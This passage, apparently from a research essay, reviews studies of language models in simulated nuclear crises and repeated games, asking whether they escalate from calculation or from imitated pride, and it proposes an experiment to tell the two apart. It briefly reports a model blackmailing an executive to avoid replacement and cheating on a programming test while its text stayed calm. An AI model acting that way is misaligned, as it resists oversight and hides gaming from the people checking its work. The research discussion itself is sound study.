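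But those outsiders existed only in the story. Each game had two players and one dispute, so only the opponent could learn from a retreat. An agent that cared only about the game's result would have ignored the outsiders, just as a dispassionate agent would have ignored the woman who watched Johnson's students. An agent that took the story as true had good reason to care about them, because Payne had told it what would follow a retreat or defeat.

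| Scenario | What Payne told the models | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Alliance test | Backing down would make allies defect to the rival | None |
| Power transition (two versions) | If the declining power backed down, it would face challenges around the world | None |
| Standoff | Losing would embolden the opponent and weaken alliances | 12 turns |
| Resource race | The loser would get none of the minerals | 15 turns |
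| First-strike crisis | The side that hesitated would face annihilation | 15 turns |
| Regime survival | Defeat would destroy the government | 20 turns |

Claude wrote its sentence about rivals worldwide in a power transition game. The game's instructions already told the declining power that looking weak would "embolden other challengers worldwide", so Claude was repeating a premise rather than discovering the incentive itself.

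Payne also gave the leaders personalities. One was image-conscious and worried about appearing weak. The other was unpredictable, had staked his reputation on challenging the established order, and cared about prestige and his legacy. Gemini, playing the second leader, wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was "a tool, not just a trait". Claude made much the same point in the same role. Some of what looks like pride or cunning in the transcripts therefore came from the personalities Payne assigned.

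Payne answers this criticism by noting that every model played both leaders and kept its own style in each role. If the briefing had controlled the outcome, the models would have behaved alike. That is a good argument that the briefing does not explain the differences between models, but the briefing could still explain what they had in common, such as never conceding.

Three of the scenarios contained no warning about reputation, and no model conceded anything in those either. On average, Claude and Gemini escalated about as far in the games without deadlines, all of which stressed reputation, as in the games with deadlines, most of which did not. GPT-5.2 escalated much less in the games that stressed reputation. So the warnings were not necessary for escalation, and they were not enough to provoke GPT-5.2. But the deadlines and the stakes changed along with the warnings, and the leaders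 kept their personalities throughout, so this is weak evidence about the warnings' effect.

### Why no model conceded

Payne offers two possible explanations for the lack of concessions. Training may have left the models able to learn to escalate but not to capitulate. Or the models may reason that any concession would be disastrous for their reputation, whatever the material situation.

These readings predict different behavior in the last turn of a game with a deadline, when a reputation with the opponent is no longer useful. A model that had refused to concede only to protect its reputation should become more flexible then. None conceded, which favors the training explanation, unless the models were still responding to the imaginary audience.

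The game's rules suggest a simpler explanation. Territory always moved toward the side that had acted more aggressively, so a concession lost territory unless the opponent conceded even more. A concession couldn't end the conflict either, because the game had no option for dividing the territory and continued after anything short of surrender. Returning to pre-crisis positions was about as safe and lost less. An agent with no pride and no interest in reputation would also have avoided those eight options if it wanted to win.

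In Fearon's terms, Payne removed the bargaining range, the set of settlements that leave both sides better off than fighting. A fairer test of whether models can concede would be whether they still refuse when such a settlement is available.

### A reputation for restraint

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline. It usually did what it had announced, and when it did not, it more often did something milder than something harsher. It issued 241 conditional threats, compared with Claude's 34, but rarely backed them with comparable action. Claude concluded that GPT-5.2's leaders "consistently back down when faced with nuclear reality" and pressed on. Payne argues that GPT-5.2's passivity had become credible, so its opponents escalated, expecting it not to respond in kind.

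A reputation for restraint may have invited attack here, but the scoring rule could also explain the result. Under that rule, a player that keeps choosing milder actions loses territory to a bolder one, even if the bolder one has no memory of earlier moves. Claude's written reasons refer to GPT-5.2's record, but in the pricing experiments, what models wrote about retaliation poorly predicted what they did. An experimenter could test whether the record mattered by hiding it from the opponent in half of the games.

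GPT-5.2 won six of its eight games with a deadline. In one, it held back for 18 turns and then chose multiple tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into all-out war. Gemini had just predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's habit of doing less than it threatened. In another, GPT-5.2 wrote on the last turn that it was behind and had no turns left to recover. It then used a nuclear weapon and won.

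GPT-5.2 was fighting for the prize, and it fought hardest when a reputation was worth least, the opposite of what the structural explanation predicts. Payne suspects that it is usually restrained because training on people's ratings of its answers gave it a high threshold for violence, which it can still cross when defeat is near.

### Copies against copies

The game between two copies of Claude was one of the shortest. Each copy rated the other's threats as credible, yet the game reached the nuclear steps on the fourth turn, and one copy had won by the seventh. Payne presents this as a problem for the theory that credible threats on both sides keep the peace. The result is less surprising under Kreps and Wilson's model of two-sided reputation, where fights become common because neither side wants to be known for giving way.

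Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the alliance test, whose instructions said they would lose their allies if they backed down. In 40 turns, neither went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, although one was slowly losing territory. The warning had little visible effect on GPT-5.2, whereas Claude repeated the same kind of warning while escalating.

Each of these pairs played only one game, and the two games used different scenarios. Payne also briefed every player on a fictional enemy leader, so the copies had no obvious reason to treat each other as copies. That could matter a good deal, because *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) describes tests of nine models in five games, in which players cooperated more when told they were more alike.

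### A war game without honor

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) describes a much simpler experiment, without allies, leaders or talk of weakness. Two models repeatedly choose between attacking and doing nothing, and the game ends after the first attack. The best result for a player is to attack while the other does nothing, followed by peace, then mutual attack, and the worst is to do nothing while the other attacks.

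Chupilkin ran 320 games, 20 for each of four models in each of four versions. The basic version has two players who do not know how long the game will last. The other versions add a third player, tell the players that there are exactly ten periods, or let them send public messages. The table shows how many games ended in war.

| Model | Basic version | Three players | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
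| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All four | 65% | 81% | 100% | 43% |

Language models don't need honor language to start wars, but a reputation for resolve played no part in these wars. An attack ends the game, so a reputation earned by attacking could have no later effect. In the basic version, 51 of the 52 wars also began in the first period, before any model had a record. The models attacked to avoid being attacked. GPT-5 wrote that attacking guaranteed it would "avoid the worst payoff". Chupilkin leaves reputation and private information about resolve to later work.

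Part of the increase in wars with a third player is arithmetic. If each copy of GPT-5 Mini attacks half the time, independently of the others, two copies will have a war in 75% of games and three copies in 87.5%, without any copy becoming more aggressive. The observed 95% is not far above that. Arithmetic alone cannot explain Claude's rise from 0% to 30%. Its written reasons in the three-player games focused on the risk of simultaneous attacks.

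The known end had the largest effect, and several models explained it by reasoning backward from the last period, as Selten did. A known end destroys the value of a good record. In the chain-store game this removes the reason to fight, while in these simulations it removed the reason to hold back.

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, found a similar pattern in ten-round games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than half the time through the ninth, then never in the tenth. Affonso compares this to a player who builds a good reputation, then defects once it is no longer useful. Anthropic's most capable models in the study still cooperated about 57% of the time in the last round, while people usually cooperate 10% to 20% of the time.

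Gemini 3 Pro therefore treated a reputation for cooperation much as a dispassionate agent would. The Claude models behaved as if they valued cooperation for itself, although Affonso allows that they may not apply backward reasoning to it. A model might treat a reputation for toughness the same way, but these games are not enough evidence to assume so. A result for one model may also not hold for its successor. Cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50% to 1.5% over a few generations.

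### Changing the role, the wording and the language

If models fight because of the situation, their choices should depend on the stakes and the other players, not on how the experimenter describes them. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 151 expert-written scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions about what a country should do. Each model saw every version of every scenario five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

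The models looked much more restrained than Payne's. Each recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its escalation answers, although they recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22%. Gemini recommended no escalation in 58% of its answers. The questions had no opponent, no score and no next turn, so a model lost nothing by recommending restraint.

Jensen and colleagues then changed only the name of the country. The models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Some of that difference may be sensible, since countries have different policies. In a sample the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. But if a name can triple the rate, telling a model that it is an image-conscious president could easily make it act like one.

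Adding sentences that said the country's survival was at stake and raised a nuclear strike as an option had smaller effects, significantly increasing nuclear recommendations for three of the eight models, by at most eight percentage points. Inconsistency between repeated runs was a bigger problem. When a model answered the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases, and in 24% the model mixed nuclear and non-nuclear answers. Payne's single games between particular pairs of models could therefore have turned out differently if they had been rerun.

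A short instruction can also make a model less aggressive. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) had one small model play eight countries over 14 simulated days. When they told it to write down private thoughts about de-escalation before acting, its average escalation score fell by 57%, and it no longer took nuclear actions in any of the ten simulations. They adapted the simulation from a 2024 war game by Rivera and colleagues, in which the model that escalated most had been trained to predict text but not yet trained on people's ratings of its answers. This evidence is old, but it suggests that some of the aggression comes from human writing and that later training restrains it.

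Changing the language of the game gives the clearest sign that human writing matters. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the final move of a game in which only their side had nuclear weapons and the opponent could not retaliate. Launching guaranteed victory. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. When it was already winning and did not need to launch, it launched in 40% of English runs and never in Japanese.

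The language a model reasoned in had more effect than the language of the question. When the prompt was in English and Claude was already winning, instructing it to reason in English raised its launch rate from 40% to 93%. When it was instructed to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37%. Five of the nine models didn't show this effect, mostly because they launched in nearly every run regardless of language.

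The payoffs were identical in every language, so a dispassionate agent would have made the same choice in each. Claude's choices differed, and the reasons it gave explain the difference. In Japanese it often wrote about moral duty and millions of lives, neither of which was in the instructions. In a game that it could win only by launching, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in Japanese that a nation that chooses genocide to win does not deserve victory. This is close to a code of honor that requires accepting defeat. Values that models absorb from people can therefore lead them to yield as well as to fight.

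GPT-5.2 appeared in all three of the 2026 nuclear studies. It was too restrained to win the games in Payne's study that had no deadline, recommended nuclear use in under 2% of Jensen and colleagues' escalation questions, and launched in at least 93% of Touchent's runs. Each result alone would suggest a different character for the model. None of the models in these studies is among the strongest now available, but newer models could be just as sensitive to the set-up.

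### States that work like emotions

Language models may also have something closer to emotion than a vocabulary borrowed from people. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 at Anthropic. They listed 171 words for emotions, including "angry", "desperate" and "proud", had the model write short stories about characters who felt each emotion, and recorded its internal activity as it processed the stories. For each emotion, they took the average activity and subtracted the average across all emotions, which gave them a direction in the model's activity that represents that emotion.

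These patterns appear in situations where a person might feel the corresponding emotion. For example, the "afraid" pattern grows stronger when a user reports taking larger and larger doses of a painkiller. The researchers could also strengthen or weaken a pattern, which is called steering, and observe how the model's behavior changed.

In one test, the model plays an office assistant that learns it is about to be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed the executive 22% of the time. According to Anthropic's summary, published under the same title (2026), steering the model toward "desperate" raised that rate and steering it toward "calm" lowered it. Moderate anger also raised it, but with strong anger the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its own leverage.

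The last result resembles the theory of anger as a commitment device, but that theory requires others to see the temper beforehand. Strengthening "desperate" in a programming test made the model cheat more, and in some cases its text stayed calm and methodical. A hidden state like that would change how an agent fights without deterring anyone, because opponents would not know about it.

Sofroniew and colleagues call these states functional emotions and do not claim that the model feels anything. They found no lasting emotional state in the model's activity. The patterns track the emotion relevant to the text at that point, though the model can look back at earlier parts of a conversation. A model could therefore carry a grudge through a long dispute only while the insult stayed in its record. An experimenter could test this by deleting the insult.

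*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) objects that the patterns may represent situations rather than emotions. People describe situations in emotional language, so a pattern drawn from stories about anger might stand for "someone has wronged this character", and the method cannot distinguish that from anger. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) compares the claim with what biologists know about emotions and discusses what a model would need for its states to serve the same functions.

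These objections matter less for how models behave in disputes than for whether models feel anything. If changing an anger-like pattern in a model changes whether it blackmails someone, while the stakes stay the same, the model is not a dispassionate agent, whatever the pattern represents. So a simulated war between language models is closer to a test of what agents do after learning from the writing of people who have pride, rather than a test of what agents without pride would do.

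That does not show that such states drove the escalation in Payne's games, because Payne used a different Claude model and did not measure its internal activity. Anthropic's blackmail scenario also did not involve future rivals. It is not yet known whether strengthening "proud" makes a model less willing to back down in front of others.

### The experiment nobody has run

To tell whether a language model fights for reputation by calculation or by imitation, an experiment must change only the number of future disputes in the prompt. No published experiment with language models appears to have done this. Payne changed deadlines together with the stakes. Chupilkin added a player, but fighting ended the game, so no later disputes could follow. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) studies language models' reputation for honesty in a marketplace. The closest design is still Tingley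 and Walter's experiment, which had four or eight entrants and used human players.

An experiment could use the agent from the introductory example, which loses 3 by fighting for an item worth 1. Suppose the experimenter tells the model that each later rival has an 80% chance of making a demand after seeing it give way, but only a 50% chance after seeing it fight. To keep the calculation simple, the model decides only the first dispute and gives way in any later ones. With five later rivals, fighting loses 3 + 2.5 = 5.5 on average and giving way loses 1 + 4 = 5, so the model should give way. With ten, fighting loses 8 and giving way loses 9, so it should fight. The break-even point lies between six and seven rivals, so the experimenter can switch which choice is better by changing only the number of rivals in the instructions.

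Other versions would change one more thing at a time.

| Change | A calculating agent | An agent acting out pride |
|---|---|---|
| More later rivals who will see the result | Fights once there are at least seven | Fights about as often as before |
| Later rivals cannot see the result | Gives way | May still fight |
| A spectator who will never make a demand | Ignores the spectator | Fights more |
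| Words such as "weak", "humiliating" and "resolve" | Ignores them | Fights more |
| The role of a proud leader | Ignores it | Fights more |
| Reasoning in another language | Chooses the same | May choose differently |

The instructions about the audience have to be explicit. Otherwise a model might give way only because it overlooked the later rivals, as many of Tingley and Walter's students did. The rivals should also follow a fixed script, because a change in their behavior could change the defender's. Models often give different answers to the same question, so each version needs many runs. Reliably distinguishing a model that fights half the time from one that fights 30% of the time takes about 90 runs of each.

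Another version should omit the 80% and 50% figures and let the model judge how rivals will react. In Dilmé and Kolb's analysis of the chain-store game, a reputation is worth more when more periods remain, so a model that understands the situation should fight more readily early in a long series than late in it. A model that passed the test with the stated numbers and failed this one would be responding to incentives but misjudging what others learn from its behavior. Models also know the chain-store game from their training, so the experimenter should disguise it, for example as a dispute between delivery agents over a loading bay.

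Even if the instructions don't mention honor, a model that learned from human writing may associate any dispute with standing firm. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) uses steering to measure and change how models play strategic games, and the same technique could weaken a model's pride-like or anger-like patterns while it faces the rivals. If the model still fought more as more rivals watched, pride would not be the reason. If the effect disappeared, the cause would remain unclear, because steering might have changed how the model understood the situation or damaged its reasoning. The experimenter would need to check that the steered model could still calculate whether fighting was to its advantage.
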